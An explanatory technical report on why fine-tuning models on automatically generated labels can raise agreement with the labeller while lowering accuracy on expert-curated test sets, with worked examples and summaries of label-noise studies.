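# Overfitting to automatically generated labels: why more fine-tuning data can lower accuracy on expert-curated test sets

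## What are generated labels, and what does an expert test set measure that they do not?

A machine learning model overfits to automatically generated labels when it learns to agree more closely with the program that wrote them, while its agreement with human experts stalls or falls. This can happen as training continues. It is common in tasks where experts can label a test set of a few hundred items but would cost too much to label many thousands of training items, such as reading radiology reports or finding names in news text. The standard remedy for a weak model is more data, but here that adds more labels from the same faulty source.

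The training in question is usually fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has already picked up general patterns from a very large body of text or images, and continue its training on a smaller set of examples for one task. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, writing for the vendor Baseten, call this the dominant way for language models to reach production. Each example pairs an input with a target. The model gives every possible target a probability, and the training procedure changes the model's internal numbers, its weights, in small steps that reduce a quantity called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set it out, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For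 a classifier with N training items, the average loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for the input and ỹ for the label in the training file. An item whose file label gets a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it contributes about 4.6. The true class of the item appears nowhere in the formula, so a wrong label pulls on the weights in the same way as a right one.

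### Where the labels come from

A generated label is one that a program assigns without a person reading the item. In this report, the labeller is that program, and the student is the model fine-tuned on its output. The research literature also uses the terms "weak", "silver" and "pseudo" labels, with slightly different meanings. Generated labels are attractive because they are cheap. Hedderich and Klakow (2018) point out in *Training a Neural Network in a Low-Resource Setting* that once an automatic labelling system is running, the amount of text to label hardly matters.

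Many labellers are sets of hand-written rules. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows four such rules applied to one film review. One rule labels the review negative because it contains "laughable". Two label it positive, one because it contains "enjoyable" and the other because its overall tone scores high. The fourth looks for "highly recommend", doesn't find it, and abstains. The majority vote is positive, which is correct in this case.

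Other automatic labellers look names up in lists or databases. Hedderich and Klakow labelled a word as a person if it appeared in a list of persons, for instance one taken from Wikipedia's categories. On the training part of CoNLL-2003, a standard English news corpus for name recognition, 53% of the name labels assigned this way were right (precision), and the lists caught 27% of the true names (recall). The usual combined score, F1, was 36%. A method known as distant supervision can use a database in a similar way to label relations between names. If the database records that a woman is chief executive of a company, every sentence that mentions both of them gets the label "chief executive". In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which no sentence about the pair expressed that relation, and the database lacked the relation that the text did support,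 shareholder.

An existing classifier can also generate the labels. In *CheXpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a rule-based labeller for chest X-ray reports and offered it as a faster replacement. Anyone who labels data with this network is using a model trained on labels that came from a program.

The labeller is increasingly a large language model. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort X-ray reports into "diseased" and "no disease", following a written protocol refined with a radiologist. They then trained image classifiers on the X-rays with those labels.

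### A pneumonia labeller

The running example is a hypothetical labeller that marks a radiology report as positive for pneumonia whenever the word "pneumonia" appears, unless "no" comes directly before it. It labels "no pneumonia" correctly but always mislabels "lungs clear of pneumonia" as positive.

Real report labellers are more careful, but they are built in a similar way. The *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) first searches for phrases that name a finding, then looks for known negation phrases within a set number of words on either side. If it finds neither a negation nor an expression of doubt, it marks the finding as present. A longer list of phrases leads to fewer mistakes, but they are of the same kind. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the English labeller, CheXpert, labelled as positive a report stating that an earlier pneumonia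 "is completely resolved". A student model trained only on CheXpert's labels made the same mistake.

### Two scores for one student

To test a student, one holds back some items from training and compares its answers with a reference. If the reference is the labeller's own output on those items, the share of matches is the in-distribution accuracy. If the reference is a set of labels that competent people assigned or checked, the share of matches is the expert accuracy. Take a student that has learned the pneumonia rule exactly, and four held-back reports:

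| Report | Generated label | Expert label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right lower lobe pneumonia." | positive | positive | positive |
| "No pneumonia." | negative | negative | negative |
| "Heart size normal, no effusion." | negative | negative | negative |
| "Lungs clear of pneumonia." | positive | negative | positive |

The student's in-distribution accuracy is 4 out of 4 and its expert accuracy is 3 out of 4. A second student that handled "clear of" correctly would score 3 out of 4 on the generated labels and 4 out of 4 on the expert labels. Anyone who used the generated labels to choose between them would therefore pick the first student, which is less accurate on the expert labels.

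When both scores are computed on the same reports, they can differ only because of items the labeller got wrong, so the gap cannot exceed the labeller's error rate, here one in four. A student that reproduces the labeller perfectly has the same accuracy against the expert labels as the labeller does. In practice, the experts have often labelled different reports, sometimes from another hospital, and then a gap between the scores can have causes unrelated to wrong labels.

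Before the final test, developers usually use a group of items called a validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weaker Than You Think* that this set can also have either generated or expert labels, even when the final test uses expert labels. Research on extracting relations from text long relied on generated labels for the final test as well, because manual checking is expensive. When Gao and colleagues built test sets with human labels, they reached some very different conclusions about which methods worked.

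Expert labels can be wrong, so a mismatch between student and expert is not always the student's mistake. McDermott and colleagues had two clinicians label the same 540 sentences from X-ray reports, and the two agreed 78.2% of the time. Agreement on everyday reports is probably higher, because the researchers picked sentences to cover every finding and every type of label, which made unusual cases more common in the sample.

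### Random noise and systematic error

Wrong labels come in two broad kinds. With random noise, once you know a report's true class, reading the text doesn't help you predict whether its label is wrong. The simplest case is uniform noise, where every label has the same chance of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely. In class-dependent noise, these chances differ from class to class but still don't depend on the individual report.

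A table called the transition matrix describes such noise. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an item of true class i receives the label j:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{Y} = j \mid Y = i)$$

Each row adds up to 1. (Some papers swap rows and columns.) Uniform noise of 10% with two classes has 0.9 in both diagonal cells and 0.1 in the other two. For a real labeller, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels on 210 reports with those of one radiologist, and their counts give this matrix:

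| Radiologist's label | GPT-4o: diseased | GPT-4o: no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased (126 reports) | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| No disease (84 reports) | 0.036 | 0.964 |

GPT-4o missed disease in 12 of 126 reports and found it wrongly in 3 of 84, so its errors lean towards "no disease".

Any labeller's errors can be counted in a matrix like this, but calling them class-dependent noise also assumes that they fall on reports at random within each row. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) state this assumption formally as the observed label being independent of the input, given the true class. They call it standard and say it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from item to item. The assumption is doubtful for GPT-4o's labels. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements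 and found that the radiologist had disregarded abnormalities of no clinical importance. That could explain the three reports that only GPT-4o called diseased, in which case those errors depend on the text of the report. It does not obviously explain the twelve that only the radiologist called diseased.

Systematic errors follow a pattern in the input, so a student can learn to predict them. Describing them requires a transition matrix that changes with the item. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that K classes then need K² functions of the input instead of K² fixed numbers. In the pneumonia example, among reports that rule the disease out, the label is always wrong if the wording is "clear of pneumonia" and always right if it is "no pneumonia". If one in ten of these reports uses the first wording, the averaged matrix has 0.1 in the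 cell for this error, exactly as it would if the labeller had mislabelled a random tenth of them. The matrix therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, which are very different for a student.

Class-dependent errors can also become systematic if they are frequent enough. The lists that Hedderich and Klakow used did not cover the class of miscellaneous names, so none of these names received the correct label. A student that can recognise these names from their context can learn to mislabel them every time.

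Language models make systematic errors when they label data. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that they tend to favour options that come early in a list and prefer longer, more detailed ones. In a small example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a model graded how specific students' study goals were on a scale from 0 to 2. Wherever the model and the experts disagreed, the model's grade was one point too high. Its written reasoning on one of these goals suggests that this happened because it also gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which the experts were not grading.

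### Memorisation and imitation

Overfitting usually means that a model fits the quirks of its development data so closely that its score on that data overstates how well it will do on new data. With generated labels, researchers use the word for two different processes.

In memorisation, the student fits wrong labels on individual training items, and those labels carry no information about how the labeller treated other items. For example, if a corrupted file reverses the label of a single report that plainly describes pneumonia, the student can fit that label only by learning something peculiar to the report, such as an odd turn of phrase. In imitation, the student learns the labeller's systematic errors. If hundreds of training reports say "clear of pneumonia" but are labelled positive, the student learns to associate the phrase with a positive label and repeats the mistake on new reports.

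"Overfitting to the labels" can mean either memorising random errors or imitating systematic ones. Zhu and colleagues (2022) use "memorise" for both, writing that neural networks can memorise arbitrary noise and that a model trained on rule-based labels has memorised biases. But the two affect test scores differently. Memorising random errors cannot help a student on held-back generated labels, because the errors there fall on other items. Imitation does help, because the held-back labels contain the same systematic errors. A developer who can test only on generated labels can therefore notice harmful memorisation, but imitation will look like progress until the student is tested on expert labels.

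### What "more training" can mean

The claim that more training lowers expert accuracy has at least three readings. A developer may add distinct examples. Or the student may go over the same examples more often, each full pass being an epoch. Or the training procedure may make more update steps, that is, more individual changes to the weights. Simple arithmetic connects them:

$$\text{update steps} = \frac{\text{distinct examples} \times \text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}$$

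The batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. With a batch size of one, a single pass over 51,200 examples and 128 passes over 400 examples both take 51,200 steps. With a batch size of 16, the single pass takes 3,200 steps. O'Neill and colleagues note that the student therefore takes more steps with a smaller batch, even in a single pass over the same data.

Confusing the number of examples, passes and steps leads to wrong diagnoses. Suppose a team enlarges its set of pneumonia reports from 1,000 to 100,000, keeps to three passes and a batch size of 10, and finds that expert accuracy has dropped. The extra reports may have taught the student the "clear of" mistake more thoroughly. But the number of steps has also risen from 300 to 30,000, and the longer training may have done damage that better labels would not have prevented. The team could also train on the small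 set for 30,000 steps, but that takes 300 passes, which gives the student many chances to memorise individual wrong labels. With a fixed batch size, changing the number of examples always changes the number of passes or steps too. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore compare runs with equal numbers of updates, so that any difference reflects the balance of repetition and fresh data, not the length of training.

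Cutting the number of passes gives the student less chance to memorise, but it does little about a mistake that keeps recurring in new reports, because the student can learn that mistake in a single pass. A finding that accuracy fell "with more data" is hard to interpret without the number of passes and the batch size.

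## How does a network come to fit labels that are wrong?

A wrong label adds to the loss just as a correct one does, but a student network often doesn't fit most of the random errors in its training data during the first few passes. Correct labels on similar items outnumber the errors and push the shared weights in the opposite direction. The network fits the errors only later, through a different mechanism.

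### One hundred reports

Take 100 radiology reports that all describe the same plain pneumonia in nearly the same words. A corrupted file labels 80 of them positive, which is correct, and 20 negative, at random. The student is a logistic model. It adds up the weights of the features in a report to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability p that the report is positive:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

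A positive label costs −log p and a negative one −log(1 − p). The slope of the loss with respect to the score is therefore p − 1 for a positive label and p for a negative one. Since the reports share their wording, they all get nearly the same p, and the gradient on a feature that all of them contain is the sum

$$80(p - 1) + 20p = 100p - 80$$

Training moves a weight against its gradient, so a negative sum pushes p up:

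| p | From the 80 right labels | From the 20 wrong labels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | −40 | +10 | −30 |
| 0.7 | −24 | +14 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −16 | +16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −8 | +18 | +10 |

At p = 0.8 the gradients from the two groups cancel. The student now classifies all 100 reports as positive, which is correct for every report but matches the file's labels on only 80. The average loss is about 0.50, and no change to the shared weights can lower it.

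Each mislabelled report still has a slope of 0.8, though, four times the 0.2 for a correctly labelled one. Only the weights of features unique to a single report can still change in response. Suppose one of the 20 mislabelled reports contains a misspelled word that occurs nowhere else. No other report affects that word's weight, so training keeps lowering it. The score at p = 0.8 is log 4, about 1.39, so once the word's weight falls below −1.39, the student classifies the report as negative, matching its wrong label. The student has memorised the wrong labels once it has done the same for the other 19 reports.

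The sums also explain why the network learns shared features before it memorises individual examples. At the start of training, the gradient is 30 on a shared feature and 0.5 on a private one in size, so under plain gradient descent the shared weight moves sixty times as fast.

In this example, memorisation does no harm to accuracy on most new reports. A report without the misspelling gets its score from the shared weights, which rise slightly further once the private weights have fitted the wrong labels. Accuracy against expert labels falls only when a private feature recurs, such as when the same misspelling appears in a new report that does describe pneumonia. A deep network builds its own features, and similar inputs share many of them, so memorising wrong labels will probably reduce accuracy on some new inputs. The size of the effect depends on the network and the task.

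### From random labels to the early-learning phase

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can fit labels that follow no shared pattern. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image classifier called Inception still fitted 100% of the training labels. Its accuracy on the test images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

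Such networks can still generalise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But the result rules out limited capacity as the reason, since they have enough capacity to memorise everything. The reason must lie partly in the data and in the way training proceeds.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which examples it got wrong. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs or random labels, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them wrong. Real data therefore contains easy examples, which fit a pattern that the network picks up early. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns before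 they memorise.

Theory supports the same order for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that these networks first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs, and fit the noise late in training. The 100 reports are a small example, with one strong correlation and many weak ones.

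The term "early learning" comes from work on remedies for wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues (2020) with identifying a phase in which networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels, which gave developers a reason to stop training early. For fine-tuned language models, it cites Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022), who trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on noisy labels to recognise names and distinguished three phases: fitting, settling and memorisation. In the 100 reports, settling would correspond to the balance at p = 0.8, where changing the shared weights no longer reduces the loss and the private weights have barely moved.

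### Memorisation measured pass by pass

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed the process on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They gave a chosen share of the training images a wrong label, drawn evenly from the nine other digits. Then they trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 passes, in batches of 256, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. After every pass they computed two fractions over the set C of corrupted images:

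$$M = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}_i] \qquad R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here ŷ is the network's answer, ỹ is the wrong label in the file, and y is the true digit. M is the fraction of wrong labels the network has memorised, and R is the fraction for which it gives the true digit instead.

After five passes, R was 96.3% with a fifth of the labels wrong, 95.7% with two fifths, 93.8% with three fifths and still 82.8% with four fifths. M was at most 3%. The network had seen each of these wrong labels five times and was overruling nearly all of them. What followed looked very different:

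| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy (mean epoch) | M reaches 10% | M reaches 50% | M after 200 epochs | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% (109) | – | – | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% (5.6) | epoch 11.0 | epoch 18.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% (4.9) | epoch 12.0 | epoch 20.1 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% (4.1) | epoch 11.8 | epoch 20.9 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% (3.1) | epoch 10.3 | epoch 23.2 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

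Test accuracy, measured against the true digits, peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, if we count the 10% mark as its start, and after 200 epochs the network had memorised 96 to 98% of the wrong labels. In the control (first row), which used clean labels, the same 200 epochs lowered test accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, so the length of training alone did not cause the damage.

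The last column shows how much memorising wrong labels affected predictions on new images. When most labels were wrong, final test accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in the file. It was 43.0% when 40% were correct and 20.0% when 20% were. Giving each test image the label of the most similar training image would produce similar figures, provided the two images nearly always show the same digit. The features used to memorise one image evidently also affected predictions for similar images, unlike the misspelled word among the 100 reports.

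Baygorrea and Gomes also checked whether the network had learned anything about the noise that carried over to new images. They measured how much the network's answers revealed about the wrong labels once the true digit was known, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.86 to 0.94 on the training images and 0.014 to 0.031 on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels. The test scores are about what the upward bias from estimating on a finite sample would produce on its own.

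The results differed in runs where the errors were less random and every wrong label was the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. With 40% of labels wrong, the network already gave 21.0% of the mislabelled images their wrong label after one pass. The figure would have been 19.4% if it had treated mislabelled and correctly labelled images of the same digit exactly alike. Nearly all of this early agreement with the wrong labels therefore came from a rule about digits rather than from memorising particular images.

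The main results also held for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and for other training methods, as long as the noise was uniform. All runs used one small network design and artificial label errors, whereas a pretrained model starts with many useful features and usually gets only a few passes over the data. The order of events should therefore carry over to fine-tuning better than the epoch numbers do.

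### What happens to the gradients

In the 100 reports, the shared wording gives all gradients one common direction, and each memorised report needs a direction of its own. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for this in larger image classifiers. They trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, its version with 100 classes, usually with half the labels wrong. At each epoch they computed a separate gradient for each image in a fixed sample, using the last layer only, and asked over how many directions these gradients spread. Their measure is the effective rank:

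$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right)$$

where q is the share of the total variation that lies in direction k. If all the variation lies in one direction, the effective rank is 1. An even spread over ten directions gives 10.

The effective rank rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, peaked during memorisation and then fell. For ResNet18, a common convolutional network, the peak on CIFAR-10 came at epoch 52 on average. The peak was higher when more labels were wrong, increasing from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% wrong labels.

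Bathula and Joshi removed images one at a time and recomputed the rank to measure how much each image contributed. Among the 100 images that contributed most, 95% had wrong labels, compared with about half of the whole sample. Images whose wrong labels the network had already memorised contributed a lot, while correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing on average. Hard images, which also produce unusual gradients, therefore don't seem to explain the result.

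The same result appeared with real human labelling errors, which made up 39.7% of the sample and 94.4% of the top 100. It was weaker in a Vision Transformer, an image model built like a language model, where wrong labels made up 69.2% of the top 100. The evidence covers only the last layer, and nobody has yet shown the same result for a language model fine-tuned on generated labels. It supports the idea that a network fits random errors through many separate small adjustments, whereas it learns a pattern through a few large ones.

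### Language models with flipped labels

The 2026 study that traced the history of early learning also ran experiments of its own, on three language models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). One task was to tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp. The researchers fine-tuned each model for three passes over 10,000 reviews with 20, 30 or 40% of the labels flipped, and tested it on 1,000 reviews with correct labels:

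| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

When a fifth of the labels were wrong, GPT-2 lost less than one point and Qwen2 lost almost four. Both models' scores fell at an increasing rate as the share of wrong labels grew further. But even at the highest rate of typing errors in the reviews, all three models stayed within half a point of their scores on clean data.

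Llama-2's score did not fall steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. It was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with 20% or none. On a second task, answering questions about a passage, it fell from 85.7 with clean data to 79.0 and then 52.2, but rose to 73.9 at the

highest share of wrong answers. Each of these scores comes from a single run, which establishes little because results vary widely with the random seed. With 40% of review labels flipped, three more seeds gave 95.7% (no damage), 83.5% (moderate damage) and 27.2% (collapse).

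*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* interprets this as a model close to a critical threshold, and the calculation for the 100 reports suggests a possible reason for one. With 40 wrong labels instead of 20, the gradient on shared features is 100p − 60. Its initial size is 10 instead of 30, and it reaches zero at p = 0.6, where the score is 0.41 instead of 1.39. The right answer is still more likely, but by so little that the order of the examples or the random starting values could change which answer a real model gives. Invalid labels may also have contributed to the 27.2%. The models had to write the label as text, and anything other than the correct word counted as an error, so a model that stopped producing valid labels could score far below 50%.

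The steep fall in the table may overstate the effect of purely random errors. GPT-2's 75.5% matches a run in which the researchers flipped the labels with the most influence on the model. When they flipped 40% at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. The study gives only final scores, which do not show how much of the loss came from memorising individual reviews and how much from a pattern that the models never learned firmly.

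### A task where wrong labels come first

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a case in which the usual order is reversed. Networks learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, some of which had a random wrong answer. Accuracy at reproducing the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the right ones, in small and large networks and with several training methods. The gap was wider when there were fewer wrong answers.

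Their explanation starts from the size of the two groups. Let L with subscript c be the summed loss on the n items with right labels, and L with subscript w the summed loss on the m items with wrong ones. For a small training step on all the data at once, the loss per item falls in proportion to

$$s_c = \frac{\langle \nabla L_c,\ \nabla L_c + \nabla L_w \rangle}{n} \qquad s_w = \frac{\langle \nabla L_w,\ \nabla L_c + \nabla L_w \rangle}{m}$$

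The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. At the start of training, the two groups' directions partly opposed each other, but each step still lowered both losses. Because the wrong group was much smaller, its loss per item could fall faster. This effect depends on using the whole training set in every step. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or vanish with small batches. Each step then contains different wrong labels, and a change that helps with one batch of them does little for the next.

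They report the same reversal on MNIST, but the evidence there is thin. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after the first pass, which was a single update. After the second pass, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the right ones. A network that gives the true digit for 2.86% of images gives one of the nine other digits for the remaining 97.14%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, the network would match 10.79% of them by chance, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the first figure. Chance cannot explain the arithmetic result, because with 113 possible answers it would match less than 1% of the wrong labels, and the networks soon fitted all their training labels.

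Networks therefore learn patterns before exceptions only when the first steps of training can pick up a pattern. In modular addition they can't, because the network receives each number as a separate symbol and nothing on the surface connects pairs that have the same answer. The network memorises right and wrong answers alike, and its accuracy on new pairs improves only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Stopping early in such a task would mean stopping before the network has learned the rule. Reports, reviews and photographs do have surface patterns, and developers usually fine-tune in small batches, so networks trained on this kind of data probably still learn the patterns first.

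The arithmetic networks also show that a network can memorise errors and still learn the underlying rule. Liu and Lu took networks trained on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong, and kept only the strongest repeating wave in each hidden unit's weights. Accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. The networks had already learned the rule, but the adjustments that fit the wrong answers had obscured it. This filter relies on knowing that waves solve modular addition. A more general method, which kept only the most important units, recovered much less accuracy.

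### Repeated passes and fresh examples

The explanation so far applies to random errors that a network trains on repeatedly. Repetition matters because a feature private to one item is useful only if that item comes back. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw their network start to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set. It could fit them because each item kept the same label on every pass.

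New examples hinder memorisation. If we add 900 more reports of the same pneumonia, with the same 20% rate of random errors, the gradient on shared features becomes 1,000p − 800. This is still zero at p = 0.8, so the student's answer does not change. But at the start of training, the shared gradient is now 600 times the size of a private one, up from 60 times. Arpit and colleagues likewise found that real networks of a fixed size needed more passes to fit all their examples as the number of examples grew, and that the increase was much steeper for noisy data than for real data.

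Memorisation can therefore explain why accuracy on an expert-curated test set falls when a student model is trained too many times on the same data, but it cannot by itself explain a fall when the student is trained on each new example once and the share of wrong labels stays the same. In that case, the wrong labels may follow a pattern, as when an automatic labeller marks every report containing "clear of pneumonia" as positive for pneumonia. The gradients from those examples then add up on the features they share and push the student towards the same mistake.

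## Why do a labeller's regular mistakes not average out, and how can they make accuracy fall?

In the example of the 100 similar reports, the shared weights settled where the student's probability of "positive" equalled the share of positive labels, 0.8. With more reports of the same kind, that share becomes a better estimate of how often the labeller marks them positive. Extra data therefore helps if the labeller's usual label is right, but makes the student more confident in a wrong answer if that label is wrong.

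Suppose a student gives each kind of report the label that most of its training examples carry, and that the labeller's errors fall independently. The chance that this majority label is wrong then depends on how many examples there are:

| Similar reports in training | Each label has a 20% chance of being wrong | Each label has a 70% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 83.7% |
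| 25 | 0.04% | 98.3% |

### Random errors leave the best rule unchanged

Let η(x) be the probability that report x is truly positive, and let every label have the same chance ε of flipping. The probability that the file labels the report positive is

$$P(\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta(x) + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta(x)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta(x)$$

With ε = 0.2 this is 0.2 + 0.6η(x), which exceeds one half exactly when η(x) does. The rule that best predicts the flipped labels therefore also best predicts the truth, and a student with enough data will learn it. The student's probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so they are less extreme than they should be, but its answers are right. The signal is also weaker, so for a borderline report the student needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples to estimate η(x) as well as it would from correct labels.

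Training can tolerate more random label noise when there are more classes. If the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the true class stays the most common label until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten digits. This is why Baygorrea and Gomes's network could still reach 86.3% accuracy at its best with 80% of its labels wrong. Each digit kept its right label 20% of the time and received any particular wrong label only 8.9% of the time. If all the errors in a class go to the same wrong class, the limit drops to 50%.

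In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared two patterns of labelling error on a dataset with 24 classes, making 57.5% of the labels wrong each time. When they spread the errors evenly over the other classes, the classifier's accuracy fell from 49.6% with clean labels to 47.9%. When every error moved the label to the next class in the list, accuracy fell to 12.0%. The true class was still the most common label for its own examples in the first case, but in the second the next class was more common.

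### When the usual label is the wrong one

A labeller can have a low overall error rate and still get most items of a particular kind wrong. The pneumonia labeller, for example, usually marks "clear of pneumonia" reports as positive. A student that keeps getting better at predicting those labels will learn to answer "positive" for such reports, even though the correct answer is usually "negative".

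An average over a whole class can hide this. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo sort publications from the DBLP computer science database into four classes. It labelled 64.7% of the papers in the "Database" class correctly, but when the researchers grouped those papers by content, accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one group to 21.6% in another. If the errors had fallen at random within the class, they would have done little harm, because the right label would still have been in the majority in every group. In the worst group, however, the three wrong classes share 78.4% of the labels, so at least one of them has 26% or more and is more common than the right one. Labelling more database papers of that kind would only reinforce the mistake.

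### What more data can reduce

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the student's error into two parts. Let P be the true probabilities of the classes given a text, P with subscript S the labeller's probabilities, and P̂ the student's. Then

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

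KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with the second set of probabilities when the first is correct, and E averages over the training sets that the student might have received. The first term is the labeller's distance from the truth, which more generated labels cannot change. The second is the student's distance from the labeller, which shrinks as the training set grows, so accuracy levels off once this distance is close to zero.

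Lu and Smith's experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on up to 5,000 texts labelled by two versions of Qwen2.5, and its accuracy levelled off earlier than with true labels. On film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference (93.8% with true labels, 93.3% and 93.0% with generated ones). On product categories, accuracy was 96.3% with true labels, 92.7% with labels from the 7-billion-parameter version, and 66.1% with labels from the 3-billion-parameter version. They checked the errors by hand and found that both the labeller and RoBERTa did badly on the rare classes.

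Taken literally, though, the formula rules out a fall. The first term is fixed and the second only shrinks, so the error could never rise with more data, and no student could ever be closer to the truth than its labeller. The approximation leaves out a third term. For a single text, the exact identity is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P) = \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_S) + \mathrm{KL}(P_S\|\hat P) + \sum_y \big(P(y)-P_S(y)\big)\log\frac{P_S(y)}{\hat P(y)}$$

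The last term is negative when the student lies between the labeller and the truth. Suppose the correct probability of "negative" for a "clear of pneumonia" report is 0.95, the labeller gives such reports 0.05, and a half-trained student gives them 0.6. The three terms are 2.65, 0.70 and −3.01, so the student's distance from the truth is 0.33. As further training moves the student from 0.6 down to 0.05, its distance from the labeller falls to zero, but its distance from the truth rises to 2.65. The same training brings the student closer to the truth on reports that the labeller gets right, and accuracy on the expert-curated test set depends on which change is larger.

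### From a plateau to a fall

The following figures are made up to illustrate the point. A labeller is right on 92% of reports and wrong on 8%. A pretrained student is fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 and then 50,000 of them:

| Training reports | Student right where the labeller is right | Student right where the labeller is wrong | Expert accuracy | Agreement with the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 91.2% | 88.0% |
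| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 89.6% | 96.8% |

If e is the labeller's error rate, a the student's accuracy where the labeller is right, and b its accuracy where the labeller is wrong, then with two classes

$$\text{expert accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b \qquad \text{agreement} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-b)$$

Expert accuracy falls between two training sizes when the weighted loss on the labeller's mistakes exceeds the weighted gain everywhere else:

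$$e\,(b_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{after}}) > (1-e)\,(a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}})$$

From 500 to 5,000 reports, the loss is 0.08 × 0.30 = 2.4 points and the gain is 0.92 × 0.03 = 2.8 points, so accuracy rises slightly. From 5,000 to 50,000, the loss is 2.8 points and the gain is only 0.9, so accuracy falls, even though agreement with the labeller rises in both steps.

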